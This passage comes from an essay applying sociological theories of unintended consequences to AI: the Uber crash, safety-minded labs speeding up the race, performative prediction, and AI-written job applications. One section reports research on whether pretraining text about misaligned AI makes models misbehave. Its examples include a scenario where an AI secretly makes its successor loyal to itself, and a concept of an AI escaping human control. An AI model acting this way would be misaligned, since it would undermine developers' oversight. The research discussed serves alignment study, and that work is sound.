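| 1.2 | Classified her as a bicycle directly ahead, recognised an emergency, and held off braking for one second |
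| 0.2 | Sounded an alarm and began a plan to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | The operator turned the steering wheel |

Each time the system changed its classification of her, it discarded the record of her earlier positions, so it could not determine that she was walking across the road. Its designers had also not allowed for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. By the time it detected the emergency, braking as hard as its design permitted could not have prevented the collision.

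Uber had restricted braking in several ways. The one-second delay gave the system time to check that the hazard was real and the operator time to take over. If the strongest permitted braking still could not prevent a crash after that second, the system did not brake hard to reduce the impact. The Volvo's factory-fitted collision warning and automatic brakes, which could detect pedestrians, were off whenever Uber's system was driving.

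The Volvo brakes might well have saved Herzberg. When Volvo simulated 20 variations of her movements, the car missed her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed perfect sensors, and Volvo had a reputation to protect. But when Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, restaged the crash with a standard car and a dummy, the car either stopped in time or slowed a great deal.

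Nine months before the official report appeared, Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote that these brakes were off because engineers feared an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors. Uber and Volvo gave the NTSB a more technical explanation. Both companies' radars used the same frequencies and might misread each other's signals, and the car's brake unit could not choose between conflicting commands. Uber said it had added the one-second delay to prevent violent manoeuvres in response to false alarms. These problems were real but soluble, since after the crash Uber changed its radar frequency and agreed with Volvo which system would take priority.

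Business Insider, which interviewed seven current and former employees in 2018 and read internal emails, described the pressure on the engineers. Uber had a new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, and the unit's leaders feared he would close it. They planned to take him on a demonstration ride around April 2018 and to hold a large public demonstration at the end of the year. In November 2017, a member of the product team circulated a document that allowed one "bad experience" per ride at that demonstration. Two days later, several engineers announced by email that they were turning off the car's ability to brake or swerve hard. A few weeks later, they restored some of the swerving but not the hard braking.

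The timing suggests a link, and one employee pointed out that gentler responses would also make for a smoother ride. But the email itself gave a safety reason. The engineers argued that a sudden stop could cause a crash if the operator did not take over and other drivers were not paying attention, so it was better to suppress such manoeuvres and rely on the operator. That argument isn't absurd for immature software, which according to one engineer sometimes mistook the shadows of branches for moving objects. (Uber denied that the car stopped for shadows.)

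So the engineers compared the danger of braking unnecessarily with the danger of failing to brake when needed, and accepted the second. A commenter on *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* goes further and finds it hard to imagine that they didn't realise the change would probably make the cars less safe. In the commenter's view, they put looking good first and perhaps told themselves that the change would make little difference. The email does not show whether the safety argument was sincere. Either way, somebody weighed the danger, so Merton's category does not cover the braking decision.

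The decision to rely on the operator is a better candidate. In September and October 2017, Uber cut the number of employees in each car from two to one, which let it run more cars. The remaining operator had to watch the road and also record events on a tablet. People are very poor at monitoring a machine that rarely fails, and they get worse as the machine improves. On the night of the crash, the operator was streaming a television programme on her phone, and she was looking down towards it for about a third of the time the car was moving. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash. It concluded that Uber had not adequately recognised the risk of inattention or found ways to control it.

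Even here, neglect explains only part of what happened. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators breaking its ban on phones and dismissed nine of them. It filmed the operators but seldom reviewed the recordings. A few days before the crash, a senior safety driver emailed the head of the unit a long list of complaints about the operators' working conditions. Uber therefore had evidence that its last safeguard was weak, but it seems that no one had the job of considering that evidence together with the braking decision. The unit had no safety division, and its head of operations, who lacked experience in safety management, doubled as its safety manager. One engineer told Business Insider that one team might not know that another had disabled a feature.

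The same gap appears in the treatment of jaywalkers. Uber trained its operators on a closed course with motorised dummies that stepped into the road, and operators told the NTSB that they met jaywalkers routinely. The software they were supposed to monitor made no provision for jaywalkers. The designers of the training had foreseen a hazard that the designers of the path prediction had either missed or postponed dealing with.

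The crash also defeated the purposes of the hurry. Khosrowshahi's ride never took place, at least not on public roads. Uber kept its cars off those roads until December 2018, then limited them to a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. If someone had asked the leaders in November 2017 whether a smoother demonstration was worth a serious risk of this outcome, they would surely have said no. Merton's explanation therefore fits the unit's leaders, who seem not to have asked that question, better than the engineers, who had asked a narrower version of it.

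After the crash, Uber made changes that dealt with both neglect and incentives. It set up an independent safety department, went back to two operators, and installed cameras that alert a supervisor when a driver looks away for several seconds. It also ended the bonuses for reaching milestones, which one former engineer blamed for most of the bad behaviour.

### Basic values and the laboratories founded for safety

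Merton took his example of basic values from the German sociologist Max Weber. Early Calvinists regarded hard work and thrift as duties to God, so they practised them without considering the consequences. People who work hard and spend little tend to grow rich, and wealth gradually weakened the austere way of life that had produced it, so acting on these values paradoxically undermined them.

Critics of the leading AI companies describe a similar pattern, usually without mentioning Merton. They argue that people who wanted AI to arrive slowly and carefully helped speed it up. Several of these companies were founded by people who feared the technology. Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010, said in 2011 that AI was the greatest risk to humanity this century. OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit that promised to develop AI for everyone's benefit, partly because its founders did not want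 Google, which had bought DeepMind, to control it. In 2021, a group that had left OpenAI founded Anthropic to put more emphasis on safety. OpenAI and Anthropic were each a response to the dangers of an earlier laboratory, and each became another competitor. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google's managers declared a "code red" within weeks and hurried out a rival.

The founders' main reply is that powerful AI was coming anyway. Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk in May 2015 that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, and that if so, it would be good for someone other than Google to develop it first. Anthropic added in its 2023 statement of its views on safety that some dangers may appear only in the most capable models, so researchers who want to study them need access to such models, and building them requires a company that can pay for them. Anthropic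 also cited its own restraint, saying it had trained a first version of its model Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research before offering it to the public.

The first part of Merton's account, that duty blinds people to consequences, doesn't fit these founders. They argued about consequences constantly. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI warned of a competitive race that leaves no time for safety precautions, and promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any careful project that comes close to building human-level AI first. If the founders did speed up the race, they had foreseen that possibility and accepted it, rightly or wrongly, so the result was unintended but anticipated.

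The paradox may hold even so, because acting on a value can undermine it even when the people who hold it see this happening. Whether it did here depends on what would have happened without these companies. Google researchers had published the transformer, the design behind modern language models, in 2017, and Google had built capable chatbots before ChatGPT appeared. Somebody would probably have started a race eventually, but it might have been several years later, and people who worry about safety think those years matter.

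Anthropic's decision to delay its chatbot in 2022 is a small piece of evidence that both sides can use. The public got a chatbot from OpenAI that same year, which suggests that one laboratory's restraint causes little delay. But people worried about AI had founded OpenAI too. The founders' reply is therefore stronger as a defence of each new laboratory alone than of all of them together. It also sets no limit on the number of laboratories, since a fourth or fifth group of worried researchers could give the same reason for starting one.

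The reply also depends on a forecast, "It is coming anyway," which is true partly because so many capable people believe it and act accordingly.

### Predictions that change what they predict

In 1936, Merton was mostly interested in predictions that defeat themselves. His example was Karl Marx's forecast that wealth would become more concentrated and workers poorer. Socialists spread the forecast, workers organised, and unions slowed the trend. Forecasters usually assume that other conditions will stay the same, but publishing a forecast adds a new condition that can affect the outcome.

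Twelve years later, Merton (1948), in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, turned to the opposite case. He imagined a sound bank that fails because a rumour spreads that it can't pay its depositors, and enough of them believe it and withdraw their money. The person who spread the rumour can then point to the closed bank as proof. Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as a false view of a situation that leads to new behaviour, which then makes the false view come true.

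Merton's main subject was racism. White trade unionists in the United States kept Black workers out of their unions, saying they were strikebreakers. Because those workers could not join unions and had few other ways to find a job, many did take work from employers whose staff were on strike. As evidence that exclusion caused the strikebreaking, and not the reverse, Merton pointed out that Black strikebreakers had virtually disappeared in industries where unions had begun to admit Black workers.

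*Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (Biggs, 2011) makes the definition stricter. A belief must lead to behaviour that makes it true, and the outcome would have been different if the belief had been different. At least some of the people involved must also wrongly think that the belief merely reflected the facts. British drivers keep left because they expect other drivers to do so, but this is a convention rather than a self-fulfilling prophecy, because nobody misunderstands why the expectation comes true. Biggs also doubts some of Merton's own examples. White Americans denied Black children a decent education and said that the children were less intelligent, but the belief may have been an excuse for hatred, in which case changing it would not have changed the schools.

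By this standard, "AI is coming anyway" is a borderline case. Little would have changed if one founder in 2015 had thought otherwise, but progress would probably have been slower if most of the researchers and investors had. Many founders, though, know that laboratories hurry because other laboratories hurry, which makes them more like the British drivers than the bank's depositors. The belief is a self-fulfilling prophecy only for people who think the speed of progress depends only on the technology.

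Self-fulfilling prophecies are hard to detect because ordinary, accurate beliefs are also followed by the outcome they predict. A bank that depositors expect to fail may fail because it really is insolvent. Biggs therefore favours experiments that change only the belief. In the best-known one, researchers chose pupils at random, told their teachers that these pupils had unusual potential, and compared their results with other pupils' at the end of the year.

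### Performative prediction

Machine-learning systems make far more predictions than forecasters could in Merton's day, and companies act on them automatically. A bank uses a predicted risk of default to set an interest rate, and a navigation app's predicted delay sends drivers down another road. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) mathematically analyzed predictions that influence what they predict. Engineers had usually noticed the effect only as a change in the data after a model went into use, and had dealt with it by retraining the model.

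Let *θ* stand for a model's settings and *D*(*θ*) for the data that appear once people use that model. Conventional theory assumes that the data would be the same whatever the model. Here they depend on it, which gives two different ideas of a good model:

- A model is performatively stable if no other model would make smaller errors on the data that it has itself brought about. Retraining it on those data leaves it unchanged.
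- A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk, meaning the average error each model makes on the data that it would itself bring about.

Suppose a lender charges a group of borrowers more when it predicts more defaults, and the higher repayments push some of them into default, so that the actual default rate is 6 per cent plus 0.4 times the predicted rate. The lender first predicts 6 per cent and sets its charges accordingly, and 8.4 per cent default. It retrains the model to predict 8.4 per cent and raises its charges, and 9.4 per cent default. The next rate is 9.7 per cent, and the sequence settles at 10 per cent, the stable point where prediction and outcome agree.

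The lender now predicts that 10 per cent of these borrowers will default, and 10 per cent do, so its predictions look accurate. But its own charges cause 4 of those 10 percentage points, and no one could tell this from its records. A manager who concluded that these borrowers had always been a 10 per cent risk would be making the mistake that Biggs requires for a self-fulfilling prophecy.

If we count a default as 1 and a repayment as 0, and score each model by its average squared error, the stable prediction of 10 per cent has an error of 0.09. A prediction that nobody will default has an error of 0.06, because it keeps charges so low that only 6 per cent of borrowers default. This second model is optimal because it changes borrowers' behaviour, even though it is wrong about the default rate and the stable model is right. *Performative Prediction*, a later review of the field by Hardt and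 Mendler-Dünner (2023), calls this steering and distinguishes it from learning, the other way of reducing error. Steering happens to help borrowers here, but a score that rewards predictability does not account for people's welfare. In another market, the easiest people to predict might be those the model had ruined.

Retraining does not always converge on a prediction that comes true. Suppose that drivers avoid any road for which an app predicts a long delay, and that the actual delay in minutes is 44 minus 1.2 times the prediction. A prediction of 20 minutes would come true. But if the app starts by predicting 22, the actual delay is 17.6. When the app then predicts 17.6, drivers return to the road and the delay rises to 22.9. A prediction of 22.9 leads to a delay of 16.5, and the error keeps growing with each round. In simple examples like this, retraining converges only if a change of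 one unit in the prediction moves the outcome by less than one unit. Perdomo and colleagues prove a general version, in which convergence depends on how strongly the data respond to the model and on the shape of the measure of error.

Later work has made stability look easier to reach. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that a broad class of methods that learn continuously from new data will reach it. They need only the standard property that, over time, their average error comes close to that of the best fixed model in hindsight. This helps engineers, because the model no longer has to keep adjusting to its own effects. But it also means that a company can reach a self-confirming model by following ordinary good practice, without trying to or noticing, which is less welcome for borrowers.

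*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) asks whether predictors that match the outcomes they influence are valuable. The lending example suggests that accuracy alone can't show that they are. An auditor who checked only whether predictions came true would pass the lender at 10 per cent. A better audit would copy the experiment on teachers by charging a random group of borrowers the lower rate and checking whether fewer of them default.

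How much a prediction steers people also depends on who makes it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner review performative power, a measure of how far a platform can steer its participants through its predictions. A dominant lender may have a lot of it, while a small lender whose customers can borrow elsewhere has little. Borrowers also adapt on purpose, for instance by closing accounts to improve a credit score. Perdomo and colleagues treat this gaming as a special case of the same theory.

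### Warnings about AI as training data

Merton thought that self-altering predictions were unique to human affairs, since a forecast of the return of Halley's comet has no effect on its orbit. Language models complicate this, because companies train them on internet text that includes science fiction, news stories and research papers about machines that deceive people and seek power. A model might learn from this text that AI behaves this way, in which case the people who wrote the warnings would have contributed to the behaviour they feared.

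Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this by training language models from scratch. Each had 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by commercial standards, and was trained on about 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). The researchers trained one model on ordinary web text and another on web text with most discussion of AI filtered out, along with passages about wicked machines and other non-human minds. They trained two more on the ordinary text plus about 1 per cent of artificial documents, such as invented news articles, papers and stories. One model's documents showed AI systems misbehaving in high-stakes situations, and the other's showed them behaving well in the same situations.

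The researchers then gave the models 4,174 short scenarios, each with one aligned and one misaligned choice. In one, based on the forecast *AI 2027*, an AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to its developers' specification or, secretly, to itself. The artificial documents covered situations similar to those in 2,671 of the scenarios, which were drawn from articles and similar sources. The researchers held back the other 1,503, which were based on textbooks, to see whether any effect would carry over to situations the documents had not covered. The table gives the share of misaligned choices before any further training.

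| Text the model read | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

The evidence that good examples help is strong. The share of misaligned choices fell by about four-fifths, and by slightly more on questions that the documents did not cover. The effect persisted after post-training, the later stage when developers teach a model to be a helpful assistant. After all four models had the same post-training and were instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on text about aligned AI made misaligned choices 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the one trained on ordinary text.

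The evidence that warnings do harm is weaker. Extra documents about misaligned AI raised the figure only from 45 to 51 per cent on the article questions and not at all on the textbook ones. Random answers would score 50 per cent, so the rise may mean that the model had lost its preference rather than acquired a bad one. After post-training, the model trained on the extra bad examples did better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for later training to target. But the harm did last when they added the same kind of documents only towards the end of the first stage of training.

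The filtered model is better evidence for the worry, because it was trained without most of the usual discussion of AI and made far fewer misaligned choices. But the filter flagged about 9 per cent of the main training data and removed neutral and favourable discussion of AI along with the warnings, so we cannot tell from the experiment how much of the improvement came from removing the warnings.

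Tice and colleagues state several other limits. Choosing between two written options is very different from acting in a realistic situation, and their models were too weak for harder tests. Each training run took about 20,000 hours of processor time, too much for them to repeat, so they don't know how much the results would vary by chance. Their post-training left out methods that leading companies use, and its safety examples were mostly about misuse rather than AI systems that deceive or seize control. The good examples also did nothing to prevent a known problem in which training a model on narrowly bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave badly in general.

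The amount of text may matter less than its subject. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) points out that most actual examples of chatbots in the training data show them behaving well, while discussions of superintelligent AI are far more pessimistic. A model that came to regard itself as a superintelligence rather than an ordinary assistant would therefore have mostly bad examples to follow. The paper cites an Anthropic study in which people asked a model about itself, and one of the most active concepts inside it was an AI that becomes self-aware and escapes human control. This does not show that the model planned to escape, and nobody has shown that models come to regard themselves as superintelligences as they become more capable.

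Biggs sets two requirements for a self-fulfilling prophecy. The experiments address the first, since the behaviour changed when the text did, at least for good examples. The second concerns how people interpret the result. If a model schemed because it had read about scheming, researchers would repeat the depositors' mistake by taking this as proof that advanced AI naturally schemes. They would avoid that mistake if they knew about the effect and allowed for it.

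This doesn't mean people should stop writing about the dangers. A warning reaches developers as well as models, and a developer who takes it seriously may fix the problem, so that the prediction turns out false, as its author hoped. Keeping quiet would lose that benefit for an uncertain gain. Tice and colleagues found that adding good examples worked much better than removing discussion of AI, and many of their best documents described an AI that considered the harmful option and rejected it. Adding the good examples in just the last 1 per cent of the first stage of training gave almost the same result after post-training as including them throughout (15 per cent misaligned choices instead of 13). The models given good examples lost only 2 to 4 percentage points on tests of general ability.

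## Composition effects and what separate choices add up to

Merton's sources of unanticipated consequences mostly concern a single actor. In Raymond Boudon's examples, people are often well informed and act sensibly, but their combined actions produce an outcome that none of them intended.

### Boudon's definition and scheme

Composition effects are collective results that no participant sought. They come from interdependent actions, where one person's payoff from a choice depends on what others choose. Boudon (1977), in *The Unintended Consequences of Social Action*, usually called these results "perverse effects", which suggests that they are always bad. The sociologist Javier Cristiano (2001), in *Males involuntarios*, points out that Boudon's definition covers almost every unintended consequence of social action, and proposes keeping "perverse" for the harmful ones.

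Schooling was one of Boudon's main subjects. He found that wider access to education did not make society more equal, although its campaigners had expected it to, and that people needed more and more schooling to reach the same relative position. A family that keeps a child at school for two more years is acting sensibly, because employers compare applicants. If every family does it, each child faces the same competition as before, and every family has paid for two more years of school.

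Boudon wrote the general form of such an explanation as *M* = *M*{*m*[*S*(*M*′)]}. As Cristiano (2001) explains in *Acción racional y agentes complejos*, a collective result depends on individual actions, which depend on a situation, which depends on earlier collective conditions. In the case of schooling, the steps might be:

- *M*′, the earlier condition: there are more places in schools and universities than there used to be.
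- *S*, the situation: other people's children have diplomas, so a child who leaves early falls behind.
- *m*, the individual actions: most families keep their children at school for longer.
- *M*, the result: a given job takes more years of schooling to get, and social mobility is no higher.

The formula shows what an explanation has to supply, though it adds no facts about schools. Someone who says that cheap AI writing tools caused a surge in research papers has gone straight from *M*′ to *M*, without saying what changed for a particular author or why that author then wrote more. These steps matter in practice because a remedy may work by changing authors' situation even when nobody can take the tools away. The actors need not be individuals. Boudon used simple games of the same kind, with states as the players, to discuss how the First World War came about.

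Accounts of Boudon's idea differ on whether the participants must be surprised. *Raymond Boudon* (2014), an overview of his work, describes perverse effects as outcomes that nobody expects or wishes, and Cristiano also counts only results that the actors did not expect. But some of Boudon's own examples involve no surprise. In one, from the economist Mancur Olson, a successful strike would raise every worker's wage, including the wages of those who stayed at work. Each worker therefore does better by leaving the striking to others, and the strike fails. The workers may foresee this. Such social dilemmas are composition effects only if the definition requires that nobody sought the result, whether or not anyone foresaw it. Another of Boudon's examples, Schelling's model of segregation, works even if no resident foresees the pattern.

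### Winners, losers and by-products

A result that nobody sought can still suit some people. Cristiano sorts unintended consequences by three questions: whether the actor reached the goal, whether the by-product was the opposite of the goal or merely different from it, and whether the actor welcomed it. Cristiano adapted these questions freely from Boudon, Patrick Baert and Ramón Ramos, but the list of seven types and the choice of which to call perverse are Cristiano's own.

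| Did the actor reach the goal? | By-product | Perverse, for Cristiano |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Welcome | No |
| Yes | Unwelcome | Yes |
| Yes | Neither | No |
| No | Welcome | No |
| No | Unwelcome | Yes |
| No | Neither | No |
| No | The opposite of the goal | Yes |

Suppose a café owner uses AI to write advertisements to attract more customers. If the advertisements bring in customers but also many complaints about their tone, the owner has reached the goal with an unwelcome side effect. If they bring in only complaints, the owner has missed the goal and still has the side effect. If they put off regulars and leave the café with fewer customers than before, the result is the opposite of the goal.

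The table covers a single actor. Cristiano extends it to two people or groups who jointly produce a result. This gives 28 possible pairs, and Cristiano treats 13 as relevant. In seven of these, both sides have reason to be unhappy ("universal discontent"). In the other six, which Cristiano calls "contradictions", one side is unhappy while the other is content or even better off than it had hoped.

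In most of the well-known models, everyone is unhappy for the same reason. Cristiano thinks this has distorted the subject, because real cases often have winners. Winners have little reason to change what they do. Explaining the mechanism to everyone may be enough to start a remedy when they are all losing by it, but when some people benefit, the explanation may only show them what they stand to lose from a remedy.

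Cristiano's 13 pairs leave out one that matters for AI, in which both sides reach their goals but only one suffers from the by-product. For example, a company may sell an AI service to a customer who is glad to have it, but only the customer loses some privacy. This pair is easy to add because it is among the original 28.

Calling a result harmful also requires a standard. Cristiano lists three that people use, often together: the wishes of those involved, a theory of how a healthy society or economy works, and the analyst's own values. Most people dislike inflation, for instance, but some gain from it, and economists disagree about when it is a bad sign. The same problem arises in classifying AI harms whenever a change takes something from one group and gives it to another, so a classification should specify whose losses count as harm.

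### The competition model

Boudon's most detailed example addresses why people with better opportunities can be more discontented. Alexis de Tocqueville suggested that frustration had grown in France in the decades before the Revolution, even as reforms and rising prosperity improved people's lives. In the 1940s, Samuel Stouffer and colleagues found that American soldiers were less satisfied with the promotion system in branches of the army where promotion was more likely.

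Boudon's explanation was that better opportunities attract more competitors, and sometimes the number of competitors grows faster than the number of prizes. Werner Raub, in Gianluca Manzo's collection *Boudon Reexamined* (2025), sets out the model as a game. Each of *N* people decides, without knowing what the others will do, whether to pay *K* for a chance at one of *n*\* prizes worth *B*. The investment might be a degree and the prize a good job. Anyone who stays out gets 0. If no more than *n*\* people invest, each of them wins a prize. If more do, a lottery decides, and with *n* investors each can expect

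*n*\**B*/*n* − *K*

Boudon counts only those who invest and lose as frustrated. They compare themselves with winners who invested the same amount, whereas people who did not invest compare themselves with one another. When the number of investors, *n*, exceeds the number of prizes, *n*\*, the share of frustrated people in a group of *N* is therefore (*n* − *n*\*)/*N*.

Suppose ten people can each pay 1 for a chance at one of four prizes worth 3 each. Even if everyone invests, each person's expected gain is 4 × 3/10 − 1 = 0.2. All ten therefore invest, and six of them lose their money.

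If each prize is worth only 2, the expected gain when all ten players invest is 4 × 2/10 − 1 = −0.2, although investing is still profitable when few do it. The players cannot agree on who should stay out. The standard solution for players in identical positions is that each invests with the same probability *p*, set so that nobody would gain by changing it. Investing must then be worth exactly as much as staying out, so an investor must win half the time, since half of 2 equals the cost of investing. The expected number of investors is 10*p*, and half of them win, so 5*p* must equal the expected number of prizes handed out. That number is almost exactly 4, because at least four people almost always invest. So *p* is about 0.8, eight people invest on average, and four of the ten, or 40 per cent, lose.

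Raising the value of the prizes from 2 to 3 has therefore increased the share of losers from 40 to 60 per cent. Adding prizes can do the same, up to a point. With ten people, a price of 1 and prizes worth 2, the model gives these results:

| Number of prizes | Expected share who invest | Expected share who lose |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 8% |
| 2 | 39% | 19% |
| 3 | 60% | 30% |
| 4 | 80% | 40% |
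| 5 | 100% | 50% |
| 6 | 100% | 40% |
| 8 | 100% | 20% |

Once everybody invests, another prize can't attract more competitors, so it turns a loser into a winner. As the number of prizes grows, the share of losers rises and then falls.

People can be better off on average in a market with more losers. With prizes worth 3, each of the ten can expect to gain 0.2. With prizes worth 2, they can expect to gain nothing, because together they spend 8 to win prizes worth 8. In both cases the group would do best if exactly four people invested, and every further investment is wasted. A regulator who counted disappointed people could rank the two markets in the opposite order from one who counted money.

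### An experiment with 2,114 people

Joël Berger, Andreas Diekmann and Stefan Wehrli, writing in the same collection, tested the model online in the summer of 2020 with 2,114 Americans. They randomly assigned participants to groups of 6 or 20 and told them the group size and the number of prizes. Each participant then decided whether to compete. Winners, drawn at random, received $2, losers $0.55, and those who stayed out $1.

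With these payments, competing is worthwhile for anyone with a more than 31 per cent chance of winning. The researchers gave some groups a single prize and others many. The rest received the number of prizes at which the model predicts the most losers, two for groups of 6 and seven for groups of 20.

| Group size | Prizes | Competed: predicted | Competed: observed | Lost: predicted | Lost: observed |
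|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 53% | 66% | 37% | 51% |
| 6 | 2 | 100% | 76% | 67% | 43% |
| 6 | 5 | 100% | 83% | 17% | 7% |
| 20 | 1 | 16% | 58% | 11% | 53% |
| 20 | 7 | 100% | 73% | 65% | 38% |
| 20 | 15 | 100% | 85% | 25% | 11% |

More prizes attracted more competitors, as Boudon expected. But the share of losers fell at every step instead of rising at first, because far too many people competed when there was one prize and too few when there were several. In the groups of 20 with one prize, about 12 people competed, so each had a roughly 9 per cent chance of winning and an average payment of 67 cents, less than the dollar they could have taken instead. With seven prizes, more than a quarter of participants took the dollar, although competing would have paid them about $1.20 on average.

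Berger and colleagues conclude that people greatly overrate their chances when the group is large and the opportunity small. They are cautious because earlier experiments with groups of six had mostly not found too many competitors for a single prize. Their predictions also assumed that people care only about their own money and are indifferent to risk. Participants played once, so they could not learn from losing. Many people dropped out of the large groups with 15 prizes, where the wait for results was long, but few did in the conditions most relevant to the missing rise.

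Of Boudon's assumptions, the experiment best supports the one that losers are more frustrated than everyone else. On a scale from 0 to 10, losers were about 3 points more frustrated than winners and 2.7 points more than people who had stayed out. Participants could also pay up to 10 cents to destroy five times that amount of someone else's earnings. Among losers, 52 per cent paid something, compared with 22 per cent of those who had stayed out. But 40 per cent of winners did too, which disappointment cannot explain. They may have feared an attack from the losers, or competitive people may be more aggressive.

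The experiment tested the model in the form Raub gave it in 1984, with the standard solution. Boudon had instead supposed that players would compare the number of ways to win with the number of ways to lose, and that this would tacitly coordinate them. Even so, the paradox depends on people responding strongly to better odds, and these participants responded weakly. The model shows that better opportunities can produce more losers, but whether they do in a particular market has to be measured.

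### Criticisms of Boudon

The French political scientist Pierre Favre (1980), in *Nécessaire mais non suffisante* ("necessary but not sufficient"), credited Boudon with showing how the logic of a situation produces results. But he objected that Boudon ignored how situations come to have the structure they do and the dispositions that people bring to them. On this view, analysts need Boudon's approach but cannot rely on it alone.

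Boudon's scheme partly explains where situations come from. It includes earlier conditions, and one can apply it again to ask which actions produced them. This works well when the conditions grew out of many people's choices. It works less well when one party wrote the rules, as the owner of an online platform does, because the important question is then why that party chose them. An analysis that takes the rules as given can hide the fact that they were the owner's decision.

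Favre's point about dispositions is stronger, and the experiment supports it. All participants with the same group size and number of prizes faced the same situation, but those more willing to take risks competed more often, and people with graduate degrees competed less often than those who had not gone beyond high school. Boudon did accept that what counts as rational depends on a person's circumstances. Cristiano goes further and treats the scheme as purely a logical structure, in which people can act from habit or routine as well as calculation. That reading suits AI because people often click, scroll and accept suggestions without deliberating.

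Raub makes a related distinction between the table of payoffs, which describes the situation, and the assumption that people are rational, which predicts what they will do in it. One can therefore keep the table and replace the assumption. The model then survives the experiment's unfavourable results, but the table yields no predictions on its own. Manzo makes a different criticism, that Boudon's actors depend on "others" in the abstract and that he paid little attention to the networks of particular people who compare themselves and copy one another. Later simulations suggest that comparing oneself with one's neighbours strengthens the effect Boudon described.

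Philippe Van Parijs found the notion of a perverse effect obscure and otherwise defective, and drew on the philosopher Jon Elster to repair it. Elster's theory of social contradictions distinguishes two cases that Boudon's term combines. In "counterfinality", each person acts on a belief that would be true if few others acted on it but is false because many do. For example, drivers take a side street to avoid traffic and find it congested because many others have done the same. In "suboptimality", each person correctly expects what the others will do, yet all of them end up worse off than they could have been. Better information would therefore help the drivers but not Olson's workers, who already know what the others will do.

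### AI-written job applications

Employers used to learn something about applicants from cover letters because the letters took effort to write. Economists explain this with Michael Spence's 1973 theory of signalling, in which a difficult action reveals ability if able people find it easier. Language models now let anyone produce a tailored letter with almost no effort. Each applicant wants a better letter, but together they make letters useless as evidence. This closely fits Boudon's definition, although the economists who study the effects do not use his terms.

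In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where workers send employers a short written proposal and a price. They used a language model to score how closely each proposal fitted the job. Before such models were common, a proposal that scored one standard deviation higher improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as cutting the price by $26, when prices ran from $30 to $250. Employers had good reason to favor well-tailored proposals, because they took more effort, and that effort predicted whether the worker would complete the job.

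After language models spread, employers' willingness to pay for a tailored proposal fell sharply, and tailoring no longer predicted success. Freelancer.com introduced its own tool for writing proposals in April 2023. Among proposals written with it, those that looked most carefully tailored tended to have taken workers less effort.

To estimate the consequences, Galdin and Silbert fitted a mathematical model to the market before language models and then removed the proposals, so that workers competed on price and on visible facts such as their ratings. In the simulation, employers hired workers from the top fifth of ability 19 per cent less often and workers from the bottom fifth 14 per cent more often. This happened partly because ratings and other visible facts accounted for only about 3 per cent of the variation in ability, so employers could tell little about ability without the proposals.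 Able workers also tended to have slightly higher costs, which made it harder for them to win on price.

Average wages fell by 5 per cent in the simulation, and workers as a group lost 4 per cent of the benefit they got from the market, even counting the effort they saved on writing. Employers gained less than 1 per cent, because lower wages more than made up for weaker workers. The simulation isolates one effect of language models and holds everything else fixed, so these figures do not measure what happened on the site.

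Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, also used data from Freelancer.com. They too found that cover letters had become much less informative, but they found no evidence that overall hiring rates or wages had changed. The two results conflict less than they seem. Galdin and Silbert's simulated fall in the hiring rate is only 1.5 per cent, which would be hard to detect while so much else was changing. The total number of hires can also stay the same even if different people are hired.

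Researchers still disagree about what employers can use in place of cover letters. Cui, Dias and Ye suggest that the damage could be worse in markets with fewer credible alternatives, which implies that the alternatives on Freelancer.com are of some use. But Galdin and Silbert's estimate of 3 per cent suggests they are of very little use. Following the same workers over time and checking who completed their jobs would help settle this.

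Cui, Dias and Ye also warn that applications could multiply where there are fewer limits on them. The competition model shows what might happen. Suppose the same ten people compete for four prizes worth 2 each, and AI halves the effort each must invest to compete, from 1 to 0.5. All ten now invest, and the share of them who invest and lose rises from 40 to 60 per cent. But each loser wastes half as much effort, so the total waste falls from 4 to 3. Easier applications can therefore lead to more rejections but less wasted effort, not counting the time employers spend reading them.

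If the simulation is right, weaker workers get more jobs, stronger ones get fewer, and employers notice hardly any change in what they get for their money. The people with the most power to redesign hiring on the site therefore have little reason to do so.

Text and clicks do not record what people expected, so what each side foresaw is partly guesswork. Applicants who used AI surely expected a better letter for less work, and probably did not think about what would happen when everyone had one. Employers seem to have noticed the change quickly, since they stopped paying more for tailored proposals. Freelancer.com could see more of the market than anyone else when it released its tool, but it is unknown whether the company foresaw the loss of information.

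An individual applicant who understood all this and wrote every letter without AI would not have gained much, and would have spent hours on evidence that employers no longer trusted. If Freelancer.com had never built its tool, workers could have pasted the job description into ChatGPT instead. So the harm passes the counterfactual test for structural harm, at least for those two choices. The platform could still change the situation in other ways, for example by offering short paid trials that AI cannot complete as easily as it writes letters, though such trials may be hard to find as AI improves at coding.

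### The rise in research papers and arXiv's cap

Research papers have followed the same pattern as cover letters. Volunteer moderators check every paper submitted to arXiv, the largest server for preprints (papers made public before peer review). On 1 October 2026, arXiv limited every submitter to two new papers a month. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026), which announced the limit, explains that before AI, the work involved set a practical limit on how many papers a person could write, so moderators had to restrain only the few who far exceeded it.

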